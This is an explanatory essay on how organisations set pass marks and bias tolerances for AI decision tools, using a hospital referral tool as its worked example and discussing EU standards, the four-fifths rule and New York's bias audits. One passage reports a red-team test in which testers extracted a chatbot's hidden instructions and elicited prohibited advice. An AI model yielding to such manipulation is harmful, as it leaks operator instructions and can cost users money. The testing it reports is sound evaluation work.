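The best score in a small test is also partly luck. Suppose ten nurses all have a true sensitivity of 85%, and the hospital tests each of them on 50 sick patients. The highest score will typically be about 92%, the figure in the table. A hospital that wants to use its best nurse as the standard should measure that nurse's sensitivity in a new test, separate from the one used to choose the nurse.

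The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads to be safer than they would be without the vehicles. The Act uses neither the average driver nor the best driver as its benchmark. The average would be a lower standard, because it includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones.

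A "careful and competent driver" standard fits what people expect of a driver much better than a statistical average does. But accident records cover all drivers, so an analyst has to estimate how often the careful and competent ones crash. One approach is to remove crashes that involve alcohol, fatigue or speeding, along with the miles those drivers covered. The standard becomes stricter as the analyst removes more kinds of bad driving, so the phrase "careful and competent" allows a wide range of thresholds.

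The Act is in place, but the government was still consulting on the principles in 2026. According to ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), published in September by an intelligent transport association, the draft principles cover traffic rules, vehicle control, hazards, road and weather conditions, predictable behaviour, operation within defined limits, and the protection of vulnerable road users. ITS UK supported the draft as a sensible foundation. Each of these kinds of behaviour would need a measure and a pass mark before a vehicle could fail it. In late November, Salisbury (2026) reported in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* that MPs had debated automated vehicle safety and that the IMI, a motor industry body, wanted compulsory competence standards for technicians who work on driverless vehicles.

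### Comparison with the existing procedure

The nurses in the hospital's test found 85% of sick patients, but in ordinary weeks, with interruptions and holidays, they find 80%. The lower figure is more relevant to whether patients will be better off with the tool.

But this method sets a low standard if the existing procedure is poor. A tool with 81% sensitivity would pass while missing 38 patients a year. The hospital may also never have measured how many sick patients its nurses miss. Some of those patients are diagnosed at another hospital and don't appear in its records, which would make the nurses' sensitivity look higher than it is.

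Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give reasons to set the minimum above or below the existing level. A less accurate system may be acceptable if it only helps to direct scarce appointments to the patients who most need them. A system may need to do better than the procedure it replaces if its decisions are hard to contest or it could be biased. If the task is entirely new, there is no existing level to compare with, so the organisation has to judge the harms directly.

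### A limit on tolerable risk

Safety regulators in other fields have put numbers on such judgements. The UK's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), suggests that a risk of death imposed on members of the public is intolerable above about 1 in 10,000 a year, and that a risk below about 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable. Between these levels, organisations must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

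If the hospital borrowed the upper limit, it would accept at most one avoidable death among its 10,000 referrals. If one in 20 missed patients would die because of the wait, the hospital could miss no more than 20, which gives a minimum sensitivity of 90%. The minimum would be 80% if the death rate among missed patients were one in 40, and 95% if it were one in ten. The hospital may not know this rate to within a factor of four, so the limit looks more precise than it is. The choice of denominator also matters, because one death is 1 in 10,000 referrals but 1 in 200 patients with the disease.

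More fundamentally, limits of this kind suit hazards that an activity creates, such as those from a chemical plant or a driverless car, but the disease exists whether or not the hospital buys the diagnostic tool. Sorting by hand misses 40 patients, which on the same assumption leads to two deaths a year. A tool that missed 21 would fail the limit, and the hospital would go back to missing 40. The method works better for dangers the tool itself introduces, such as filing unreadable letters as routine.

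*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that established risk standards use explicit methods to determine tolerable risk, while the developers of the most advanced AI models usually rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger particular safeguards. These thresholds don't specify how much risk may remain once the safeguards are in place.

As *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) points out, Article 9(5) of the AI Act requires providers to judge both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk to be acceptable, but the Act does not fully determine the principles for deciding what is acceptable. A provider can't meet the requirement by showing that fifty small risks are each acceptable if their total is not.

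CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard, *AI Risk Management* (2026), known as prEN 18228, follows the same structure. It defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. It has separate processes for setting acceptability criteria for individual risks and for the overall risk, and it applies them to foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. It also instructs providers to take account of the state of the art, defined as generally accepted good practice rather than the latest research. An annex covers the objective evidence behind the criteria. The draft leaves the acceptable levels to providers, so it is useful to the hospital mainly because a supplier following it should have written criteria that the hospital can ask to see.

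The text could still change. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists a German public consultation on it that ran until 11 November 2026, and iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* gives 30 March 2027 as the publication date.

### Weighing misses against false alarms

The cost method asks how many false alarms are as bad as one missed patient. If the answer is *k*, the total harm from a year's errors, measured in false alarms, is:

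total = (*k* × missed patients) + false alarms

Suppose the supplier offers three settings for the decision cut-off. At the setting with 85% sensitivity and 88% specificity, the tool misses 15% of 200 sick patients, or 30, and raises false alarms for 12% of 9,800 healthy ones, or 1,176. If one miss counts as much as 50 false alarms, the weighted total is (50 × 30) + 1,176 = 2,676. The table gives the total for each setting, with the lowest in bold.

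| Sensitivity / specificity | Missed | False alarms | Total if *k* = 50 | Total if *k* = 100 | Total if *k* = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% / 88% | 30 | 1,176 | **2,676** | 4,176 | 7,176 |
| 90% / 80% | 20 | 1,960 | 2,960 | **3,960** | 5,960 |
| 95% / 65% | 10 | 3,430 | 3,930 | 4,430 | **5,430** |

The model's best setting differs from column to column only because the value placed on a missed patient changes.

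Raising sensitivity from 85% to 90% finds 10 more patients and adds 784 false alarms, or about 78 for each extra patient. Raising it from 90% to 95% adds 147 false alarms for each extra patient. The 90% setting is therefore best for any *k* between about 78 and 147. This makes agreement easier, because a specialist who puts *k* at 80 and a patient who puts it at 140 would choose the same setting.

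At the specialist clinic, where the disease is more common, the same two changes of setting add only about 6 and 12 false alarms for each extra patient found. The 95% setting is best there if missing a patient is worse than 12 false alarms, and hardly anyone would dispute that it is.

#### From a cost to a pass mark

The best of the three settings may still not be good enough. To check, the hospital can apply the same calculation to what it does now. Nurses who sort letters by hand find 80% of sick patients and leave 85% of healthy ones in the routine queue, so they miss 40 patients and raise 1,470 false alarms. With *k* at 100, their total is 5,470, and a tool with a lower total does less harm than the nurses.

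A specificity of 75% means 2,450 false alarms, which leaves room for the equivalent of 3,020 more, or 30 missed patients. The minimum sensitivity is 85%, so the hospital's invented requirement is just enough to match hand-sorting.

With *k* at 50, the minimum sensitivity at the same specificity rises to 90%. This is because the tool raises 980 more false alarms than the nurses do, and when the hospital gives each missed patient less weight, the tool has to find more patients to make up for those false alarms.

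Setting separate minimums can also rule out good tools. A tool with 84% sensitivity and 95% specificity would miss 32 patients and raise 490 false alarms. When *k* is 100, its total would be 3,690, which is lower than for any of the supplier's settings, yet it would fail the 85% minimum for sensitivity. The hospital could avoid this by limiting the total instead. Since matching the nurses' total would hardly justify buying software, it might set the limit 20% lower, at 4,376. The supplier's first two settings would meet that limit, but the 95% setting would not.

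#### Finding the value of *k*

The hospital can estimate *k* by putting a price on both errors. If a wasted appointment costs £200 and the hospital values avoiding a harmful delay at £20,000, *k* is 100. If it adds £200 for the worry and travel that a false alarm causes a healthy patient, *k* falls to 50 and the best setting changes. Alternatively, it can ask people how many unnecessary appointments they would accept to have one more sick patient seen early. Their answers may vary with how the question describes the disease, so asking more than one group is worthwhile.

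The method treats every false alarm as equally harmful. This fails when the clinic is full, because each extra false alarm then delays care for somebody who is sick. The 95% setting produces more flags than the clinic has urgent appointments, so even a hospital that sets *k* to 200 shouldn't choose it without adding appointments. The method also treats all missed patients alike, although a month's delay will harm some far more than others.

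Even so, this is the best starting point for the referral tool. It uses figures the hospital can measure and expresses the disputed judgement as a single number that people can challenge.

### Harms that cannot be traded

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues object that assuming a valid value of *k* exists is itself a moral position. The assumption implies that someone can weigh a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service, and some philosophers argue that such values have no common scale.

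The tool needs a cut-off, so a hospital that uses it has to trade missed patients against false alarms. A hospital that chooses the 90% setting over the other two acts as if one miss were as bad as somewhere between 78 and 147 false alarms, whether or not anyone calculated this. A hospital willing to accept any number of wasted appointments to avoid one miss would have to send all 10,000 patients to a specialist.

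Still, the objection is right about some harms. The calculation adds up errors regardless of who suffers them. A tool could achieve a low total while missing nearly every sick patient with a learning disability, and fewer false alarms for everyone else wouldn't make that acceptable. Similarly, saving staff time doesn't justify a benefits agency wrongly stopping a family's income. The draft European standard has a separate annex on fundamental rights, which includes guidance on setting criteria for when interference with them is acceptable.

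The hospital can deal with this by setting limits that apply regardless of any savings, then using costs to choose among the options that meet them. If it required at least 90% sensitivity, it would reject the 85% setting even if a miss counted as only 50 false alarms. Someone still has to choose the limit, and a very strict one would exclude every available tool and leave patients with the nurses' 80% sensitivity. But because the limit is stated explicitly, people can debate it without having to work it out from a total cost.

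### Figures set by a regulator or fixed for a trial

A figure set by a regulator is easy to check, and a supplier can't adjust it to suit its product. Such figures work best when a product has one narrow use and there is an agreed way to find the right answer. The EU's common specifications for high-risk laboratory tests (2022), for example, require HIV screening tests to reach a specificity of at least 99.5% among blood donors. The infection and the purpose of the test are much the same in every blood bank, whereas hospitals that might use a referral tool differ much more from one another.

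The eye-screening system IDx-DR shows how a threshold can work without a general rule. It checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness, and gives primary care staff a referral recommendation without a specialist reading the images. Before the main trial, the researchers set a minimum sensitivity of 85% and a minimum specificity of 82.5% for detecting disease that was more than mild.

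*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) reports the results of a trial that enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at ten American primary care sites. The clinics' own staff took the retinal photographs.

| Measure | Fixed in advance | Result | 95% confidence interval |
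|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The system passed, and the US medical regulator, the FDA, authorised it in April 2018. The trial met most of the conditions for a meaningful requirement: it took place in ordinary clinics, the staff who would use the system operated it, and an independent centre graded more detailed images to establish the right answer. The researchers also reported that the system could give a result for 96.1% of participants.

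The system passed on sensitivity, but the confidence interval extends down to 81.8%, so the true sensitivity could be below 85%. The system would have failed if the lower bound had been required to exceed 85%. Its specificity meets the threshold under either requirement.

A minimum based on human performance would have been much lower. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining patients' eyes directly found between 33% and 73% of cases. By that standard, a system with 75% sensitivity would have looked excellent while missing a quarter of the people with the disease. Setting a higher figure was probably right, because nobody checks the system's negative results and a patient who gets one may not return for a year. However, the FDA's later requirements for this class of device call for evidence on sensitivity and specificity but set no minimum for either.

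### The Governance-as-Code formula

The *Governance-as-Code* method combines an external minimum with the supplier's own claim:

pass mark = the higher of (floor) and (claimed level − permitted loss)

The paper applies it to robustness (how often a system withstands attempts to make it misbehave), but the hospital could use it for sensitivity. If the floor is 85%, the supplier claims 90% and the permitted loss is three percentage points, the tool must reach 87%, so it may miss up to 26 sick patients.

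Software runs the check automatically before each release and blocks the release if the system falls short. It also confirms that the declared pass mark is no lower than the floor. The formula already guarantees this, but someone could still enter a pass mark that didn't come from the formula. The software records the source of each input.

The formula works well for holding a supplier to what it has promised, but is much less helpful for deciding what the hospital needs, because all three inputs depend on judgement.

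- **The floor** comes from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. A benchmark records what current systems achieve, which may be worse than patients need or better than a simple task requires.
- **The claim** comes from the supplier, which has a reason to be modest. With a floor of 85% and a permitted loss of three points, any claim up to 88% gives a pass mark of 85%. A supplier that honestly claims 95% has to reach 92%.
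- **The permitted loss** has no natural value. A supplier that chose ten points would nearly always face only the floor.

The paper's first case study, which tries the method on an advisory chatbot in a regulated field, shows why one pass mark may not be enough. Testers made 200 attempts to manipulate the chatbot. They extracted its hidden instructions 23% of the time and got it to give prohibited advice 8% of the time. Both results failed the threshold, though the case study doesn't give the floor, claim or permitted loss behind it. Leaked instructions may only embarrass the company, while prohibited advice could cost a customer money, so a stricter limit on prohibited advice would make sense. The framework does require separate reporting for each type of attack.

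The paper states that its thresholds currently rest on expert judgement and that court decisions, enforcement and standards should supply better values over time. These sources may clarify what is lawful, but they are unlikely to establish how many missed patients a particular hospital should tolerate.

### Who decides, and what to write down

The supplier should provide evidence but not choose the pass mark. Within the hospital, specialists know what a delay does to a patient, nurses know how sorting works on a bad day, and the clinic manager knows how many appointments there are. Patients bear the consequences of both kinds of error, so the group should include someone who has had the disease and someone who has been through a false alarm. A statistician can explain how many people each option would affect, and how. One named executive should then make the decision, because people in a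 group can easily assume that someone else was responsible.

The European draft prEN 18228 similarly makes management responsible for the policy for setting acceptability criteria. People outside the supplier also have some influence on the draft. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* describes contributions to the draft from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), whose members' workplaces will use many of these systems.

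A lack of complaints does not mean that patients consent. *Acceptable Misalignment* distinguishes social acceptance of a risk from its ethical acceptability, and patients can hardly object to a miss rate nobody has told them about. The hospital could publish the threshold in terms patients can check, such as "we expect the tool to miss up to 30 of every 200 people with this disease, compared with 40 when nurses sort letters by hand".

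The AI Act will require providers to list their metrics, justify them, and give expected accuracy overall and for relevant groups. A hospital needs a fuller record of its own reasoning. The record for the referral tool might look like this.

| Entry | What the hospital writes |
|---|---|
| Pass mark | Sensitivity of at least 85% and specificity of at least 75%, agreed before anyone saw the test results |
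| Comparison | Nurses sorting by hand last year: 80% and 85% |
| Relative cost | One missed patient counts as 100 false alarms |
| Disagreement | The patients' representatives wanted 200, and the clinic manager wanted 50 |
| Overriding limit | No saving in appointments justifies a sensitivity below 85% |
| Rejected option | The 95% setting, because the clinic can't see 70 flagged patients a week |
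| Weakest assumption | The nurses' 80%, because the audit leaves out patients diagnosed at other hospitals |
| Reasons to reopen the decision | More urgent appointments, a new treatment that makes early diagnosis more valuable, or better figures for the nurses |
| Responsible person | The medical director, by name, with the date |

Organisations will be most tempted to leave out the entry on disagreement. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that people making these choices should welcome disagreement, and recording it has a practical use here. If the clinic later gains enough appointments to use the 95% setting, the hospital will already know that the patients' representatives preferred it and why the manager did not.

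## Setting a bias tolerance

The referral tool finds 180 of the hospital's 200 sick patients, so its sensitivity is 90%, above the minimum of 85%. Suppose that English is the first language of 160 of these patients (group A) but not of the other 40 (group B). The tool finds 148 patients in group A and 32 in group B, so its sensitivity is 92.5% for group A and 80% for group B. Group B's figure is below the minimum, but the overall figure is not, because group A is four times as large.

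A bias tolerance is the largest difference of this kind that the hospital will accept on a stated measure. Setting one takes six steps:

1. Identify the groups at risk.
2. Name the harm.
3. Choose a measure of that harm.
4. Choose the form of the measure: a difference, a ratio, or a floor for the worst-served group.
5. Fix the tolerance before testing.
6. Record the reasons.

EU law gives little help with steps 3 to 5. Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers to examine their data for bias, but neither the Act nor the Digital Omnibus specifies how to measure it (Grazioso et al., 2026, *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*). "Fairness" also has no clear legal meaning in EU rules on AI, according to a paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Davis & Schwemer on Fairness in EU AI Law* (2026).

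### Groups, harms and measures

The most detailed published guidance on the first steps is TS 12791, a technical specification on unwanted bias from ISO/IEC (2024). It defines an at-risk group as people whom unwanted bias could adversely affect. Several characteristics together can define such a group, such as older women who speak little English. An organisation has to consider at-risk groups even if its data don't record who belongs to them. For example, a hospital that doesn't record first languages could identify part of group B from its interpreter bookings. Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights is a good first checklist because it covers sex, ethnic origin, language, disability and age, among other grounds.

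The harm here is that a sick patient waits longer for a specialist, and this could happen more often in one group for several reasons. Grazioso et al. use a long-established distinction between pre-existing bias, which comes from society; technical bias, which comes from design; and emergent bias, which appears only in use. Family doctors might write vaguer letters after consultations without an interpreter (pre-existing), the software might handle vague letters badly (technical), and nurses might dismiss more of group B's flags (emergent).

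Four measures are in common use. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, gives their technical names as demographic parity, equal opportunity, predictive equality and predictive parity. The table applies them to the hospital, assuming that group A has 8,000 patients and 1,568 false alarms, and group B has 2,000 patients and 392 false alarms.

| What should be equal | Formula | Group A | Group B |
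|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (demographic parity) | flagged ÷ everyone | 1,716 ÷ 8,000 = 21.5% | 424 ÷ 2,000 = 21.2% |
| Sensitivity (equal opportunity) | sick and flagged ÷ sick | 148 ÷ 160 = 92.5% | 32 ÷ 40 = 80.0% |
| False-alarm rate (predictive equality) | healthy and flagged ÷ healthy | 1,568 ÷ 7,840 = 20.0% | 392 ÷ 1,960 = 20.0% |
| Predictive value, or precision (predictive parity) | sick and flagged ÷ flagged | 148 ÷ 1,716 = 8.6% | 32 ÷ 424 = 7.5% |

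A supplier that reported only selection rates and false-alarm rates could say that the tool treats the two groups almost identically. But the selection rate would barely change even if the tool found none of group B's 40 sick patients, because 98% of the patients are healthy. The tool would still flag 392 healthy people, or 19.6% of the group.

The harm should therefore determine the measure. Sensitivity suits the hospital because the harm is a missed patient. The false-alarm rate suits welfare fraud checks or police face matching, where the harm is that officials wrongly pursue somebody. Selection rates make sense when being selected is the benefit and there is no reliable record of who deserved it. Predictive value matters when staff act on a flag, because a low value in one group means a larger share of the people flagged in that group go through the process needlessly.

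Sensitivity also has a weakness, because the hospital can only count sick patients who are eventually diagnosed. If ten more people in group B had the disease but were never flagged or diagnosed, the tool's true sensitivity for the group would be 32 out of 50, or 64%. ISO/IEC tells organisations to consider what happens when a label stands in for something they can't observe. The hospital could follow up a random sample of unflagged patients in both groups, though the sample would need to be large because the disease is so rare.

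### How the form of the measure decides the verdict

The same 148 and 32 patients can pass or fail depending on how the hospital writes the comparison. The tolerances below are only examples.

| Form | Result | Example tolerance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of sensitivities, B to A | 0.86 | At least 0.80 | Pass |
| Ratio of miss rates, B to A | 2.7 | At most 1.25 | Fail |
| Difference in sensitivity | 12.5 points | At most 10 points | Fail |
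| Floor for the worst-served group | 80% | At least 85% | Fail |

The tool detects 80% of sick patients in group B and 92.5% in group A, so it misses 20% in group B and 7.5% in group A. The ratio of detection rates is 0.86, which looks close to equality, but a sick patient in group B is 2.7 times as likely to be missed. The same results therefore meet a tolerance of 0.80 on detection rates and fail a tolerance of 1.25 on miss rates, even though the two tolerances are reciprocals.

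*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) points out that the ratio between two groups changes when "no" outcomes are counted instead of "yes" outcomes. When success is common, a ratio of success rates hides large differences in failure rates. If a system's sensitivity is 99% for one group and 95% for another, the ratio is 0.96, although the second group's miss rate is five times the first's. When success is rare, a ratio of failure rates hides large differences in success rates. An employer that hires 10% of one group and 6% of another has a hiring ratio of 0.6 but a rejection ratio of only 1.04. Anyone who can choose which outcome to count after seeing the results can usually find a ratio that looks acceptable.

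A difference in percentage points is the same size whichever outcome the analyst counts, but it treats a fall from 10% to 5% the same as a fall from 95% to 90%.

A supplier can meet a limit on either the difference or the ratio between groups by making the better-served group worse off. If the tool's sensitivity for group A fell to 80%, the gap would disappear, but the tool would miss 20 more patients and nobody in group B would benefit. A supplier can't meet a floor this way, but a floor alone allows a wide gap, such as 85% against 99%. The hospital should probably use both a floor and a maximum difference.

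### Fixing the number

A bias tolerance is easier to debate in numbers of patients than in percentages. Each percentage point of sensitivity in group B equals 0.4 patients a year, so a tolerance of five points means accepting up to two extra missed patients a year in that group. The hospital might decide that this is the most it can defend, and that the 85% minimum it promised to patients overall should also hold for each group. The tool would then have to find at least 34 of the 40 sick patients in group B to meet the minimum, and at least 35 to come within five points of group A.

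Comparing the tool with the existing procedure makes the decision harder. Suppose nurses sorting letters by hand find 131 of the 160 sick patients in group A and 29 of the 40 in group B, a gap of 9.4 points. The tool would help both groups, finding 17 more patients in A and 3 more in B, but would widen the gap to 12.5 points. Rejecting it to keep the gap smaller would leave three more people in group B undiagnosed each year. If it were accepted without conditions, most of the benefit would go to the group that was already better served.

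The hospital may not have to choose. If vague letters are the cause, a nurse could read every unflagged letter that lacks a description of symptoms, whatever the patient's first language. If she found four of the eight sick patients the tool misses in group B, sensitivity for that group would rise to 90%. But a hospital is much more likely to look for such a remedy if it has set a tolerance and the tool fails to meet it.

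The written requirement could read, "Sensitivity must be at least 85% in each group, and no group's sensitivity may be more than five percentage points below the highest. If the tool misses either limit, it does not go live until an additional check closes the gap." The requirement also has to specify how certain the result must be, which is difficult with only 40 sick patients in group B. The record should explain why the hospital chose sensitivity, who asked for a stricter limit, and which groups were too small to test.

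TS 12791 requires organisations to set tolerances for "functional correctness", meaning how often the system gives the right result, before evaluating the system. They must justify their acceptance criteria, make them testable and express any that concern outputs in numbers. They must also state which stakeholders took part in the decision, and those stakeholders must indicate whether they are satisfied with how the system operates.

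However, the clause on acceptance criteria doesn't limit differences between groups. Where correctness differs, the organisation has to tell relevant stakeholders and explain why. A supplier that disclosed the 12.5-point gap and blamed it on vague letters could satisfy that part of the clause. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, note that the document is a technical specification rather than a full standard, and that it avoids the contested questions of what bias is and how to mitigate it properly.

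### Why the measures cannot all be equal

A requirement for equality on all four measures is impossible to meet when the groups differ in their underlying rates, meaning the share of each group that is sick, qualified or guilty of fraud.

In Napolitano's example, a hiring tool screens 100 applicants with blue shoes, 50 of them qualified, and 100 with red shoes, 20 of them qualified. Suppose that in each group the tool recommends 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones.

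| | Blue shoes | Red shoes |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and recommended | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
| Unqualified and recommended | 5 of 50 | 8 of 80 |
| Selection rate | 45% | 24% |
| Predictive value | 40 ÷ 45 = 89% | 16 ÷ 24 = 67% |

The tool has equal sensitivity and equal false-alarm rates, yet its selection rates and predictive values are far apart. This doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. In any group,

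selection rate × predictive value = underlying rate × sensitivity

because both sides equal the share of the whole group that is both qualified and recommended. For blue shoes, for example, both sides come to 40%. If two groups had the same selection rate, predictive value and sensitivity, they would also need the same underlying rate (unless the tool finds no qualified applicants at all). So if their underlying rates differ, at least one of the other three quantities must differ too.

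A second formula shows the conflict between predictive value and the two error rates. If *p* is the underlying rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

predictive value = *ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

If *s* and *f* are the same in both groups and both are above zero, the group with the higher *p* always has the higher predictive value. If *f* is zero, every recommendation is correct, so predictive value is the same in both groups. Even a perfect tool, however, would have unequal selection rates, because it would recommend 50 blue-shoe applicants and 20 red-shoe ones. The only way to avoid any difference between the groups on these measures is to recommend nobody, which leaves predictive value undefined.

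This result does not excuse every disparity, though it is sometimes used that way. In the hospital's example, 2% of each group has the disease, so it is mathematically possible for the tool to be equal on all four measures. Where underlying rates differ slightly, the unavoidable differences may fit within reasonable tolerances. The recorded rates may also be wrong or unjust. As Napolitano points out, past discrimination can make red-shoe candidates rarer among the successful hires from which a tool learns.

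### The four-fifths rule

The best-known numerical bias tolerance comes from American employment law. In 1978, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines, federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of "adverse impact" if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If an employer hires 60 of 100 male applicants and 45 of 100 female applicants, the ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.60, or 0.75, which is below the 0.8 threshold.

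The rule was meant as a quick way for agencies to decide which cases deserved attention, and it has obvious statistical weaknesses:

- **It overreacts to small numbers.** An employer that hires 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women has a ratio of 0.6, but changing a single hire from a man to a woman would make the rates equal.
- **It underreacts to large ones.** If an employer hires 50% of 10,000 men and 42% of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.84. The employer passes, although it has hired 800 fewer women and chance could not plausibly explain the difference.
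- **It ignores qualifications.** The perfect hiring tool in Napolitano's example would have a ratio of 0.4.
- **It can miss an accumulation of small disadvantages.** Three successive stages with ratios of 0.85 each pass, but together they give 0.61. The Guidelines deal with this by looking at the total selection process, which a supplier testing one tool can't do.

The Guidelines also allow for exceptions where a smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. Software developers tended to drop these exceptions. Watkins and colleagues describe how the rule became a "disparate impact" metric in popular fairness toolkits, usually with the majority group as the reference instead of the group with the highest rate. The two versions give different answers if a minority group has the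 highest rate.

In court, a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient to establish unlawful disparate impact, so an employer that scores 0.81 could still be found liable. Judges give more weight to tests of statistical significance. The ratio also doesn't determine which population to compare applicants with, or whether the employer had a good reason for its practice. For these reasons, *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) criticises papers that treat the rule as a rigid legal threshold.

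#### The federal retreat

Disparate impact is the legal theory that a practice can be unlawful because it disproportionately excludes a group, even if nobody intended it to. In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 told federal agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. That December, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

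The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further in June 2026, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*. Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. The opinion concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow for liability based on unequal effects alone and so push employers to make decisions based on race. It would treat selection procedures as job-related unless they were irrational or arbitrary, and require a plaintiff to identify an equally effective alternative with less unequal effects. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, a group of former agency leaders objected that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

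The Guidelines began to lose their official status soon afterwards. The federal personnel office removed references to them from its hiring regulations, effective 31 July, as NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* reports. The EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines in a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026).

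Rescission would not change Title VII. Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into the statute in 1991, so private plaintiffs and state agencies could still sue, but employers would lose the official method for showing that a test is job-related. The four-fifths rule is losing its federal backing, while the legal risk it was meant to screen for remains. An organisation choosing a tolerance now also has no good statistical argument for using 0.8.

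### Published ratios without a pass mark in New York City

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias within the year before its use. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these, dividing each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

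The ratio is essentially the one in the four-fifths rule, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without breaching it, although the figure might help a plaintiff suing under another law. The idea is that applicants, journalists and lawyers will pressure employers with bad results.

That requires employers to publish. Student investigators for *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because some may not use such tools, and the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools do this, so an employer whose tool has a poor ratio has a reason to decide that it is exempt.

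Official enforcement has been weak too. In December 2025, an audit by the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Even with full compliance, the published ratios would not show how often a tool rejects qualified people, because bias auditors don't have to measure that.

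### The draft European standard on bias

Under the EU's planned standard, prEN 18283, providers must set a tolerance but don't have to publish it, which is almost the opposite of New York's approach. DIN's *prEN 18283* (2026) lists a draft dated November 2026, which covers bias in data and bias from the design of the algorithm. According to Napolitano, a provider must identify groups at risk, starting from Article 21 of the Charter, choose and justify a metric for each risk, and fix its error tolerances before testing. The provider records these decisions in a "bias profile" in the system's technical documentation. The draft acknowledges that a provider can't optimise every bias metric at once.

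The most useful requirement may be that a provider has to show its system is acceptable, rather than presume so until someone proves otherwise. This matters most when data are scarce. Suppose a provider tests the referral tool on a quarter as many patients, and the tool finds 37 of 40 in group A and 8 of 10 in group B. The sensitivities are still 92.5% and 80%, but the difference is no longer statistically significant. A small test therefore helps a provider that only has to report finding no significant bias, but these results would not be enough if it had to show that the gap is within five points.

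The draft is weaker on real-world outcomes. It requires providers to test the data and the system's outputs but only recommends testing outcomes. In the hospital, the outputs are flags and the outcome is an early appointment. If nurses dismissed 5% of correct flags in group A and 25% in group B, about 141 of 160 sick patients in A (88%) would keep their flags, but only 24 of 40 in B (60%). The gap would grow from 12.5 points to 28, and the supplier's mandatory tests would not detect the change.

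The distinction is reasonable because a supplier doesn't control the hospital's nurses and may never see their decisions. But it means the hospital has to measure outcomes by group itself, or write a contract that requires the supplier to help.

Before the draft appeared, Davis and Schmidt warned that a standard on bias could easily be too vague to help or too rigid for the variety of systems it covers. The draft avoids being too rigid by requiring providers to choose and justify the tolerance themselves, but it doesn't specify how strong the justification must be. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), which proposes "data bias profiles" for the AI Act, asks what evidence would show that a provider had made sufficient efforts to detect and correct bias.

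### Choices that affected people cannot see

Napolitano's main criticism is that only the provider and the authorities see the bias profile. People have some rights to an explanation of an automated decision, but no right to know in advance which fairness measure the provider chose, what biases it found or how large a difference it accepts. For most Annex III systems, no outside assessor checks the profile either.

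Explaining individual decisions is a poor way to reveal bias, because a sick patient in group B who gets no flag can't tell from her own case that the tool misses her group more often. Napolitano gives the example of Facebook's job adverts, which the campaign group Global Witness investigated. In France, women made up 93% of the people who saw adverts for preschool teachers and 6% of those who saw adverts for mechanics, although the advertisers had not targeted either sex. Equality bodies in the Netherlands and France ruled that the system discriminated, but they acted only after the Global Witness investigation. Meta rejected the French ruling and argued that its algorithms are designed to show each advert to the people most interested in it.

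A short statement of the groups tested, the measure, the tolerance and the latest result reveals very little about how the software works. Providers can object that the authorities will have the full profile, that technical documentation contains trade secrets, and that figures without context mislead the public. These are reasonable arguments against publishing everything, but they don't apply to such a short statement. A public hospital could publish one whatever the standard requires, for example: "Last year the tool missed 12 of 160 sick patients whose first language is English and 8 of 40 others." New York's experience suggests that someone also has to check that the statements appear.

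### Whether a tolerance legitimises discrimination

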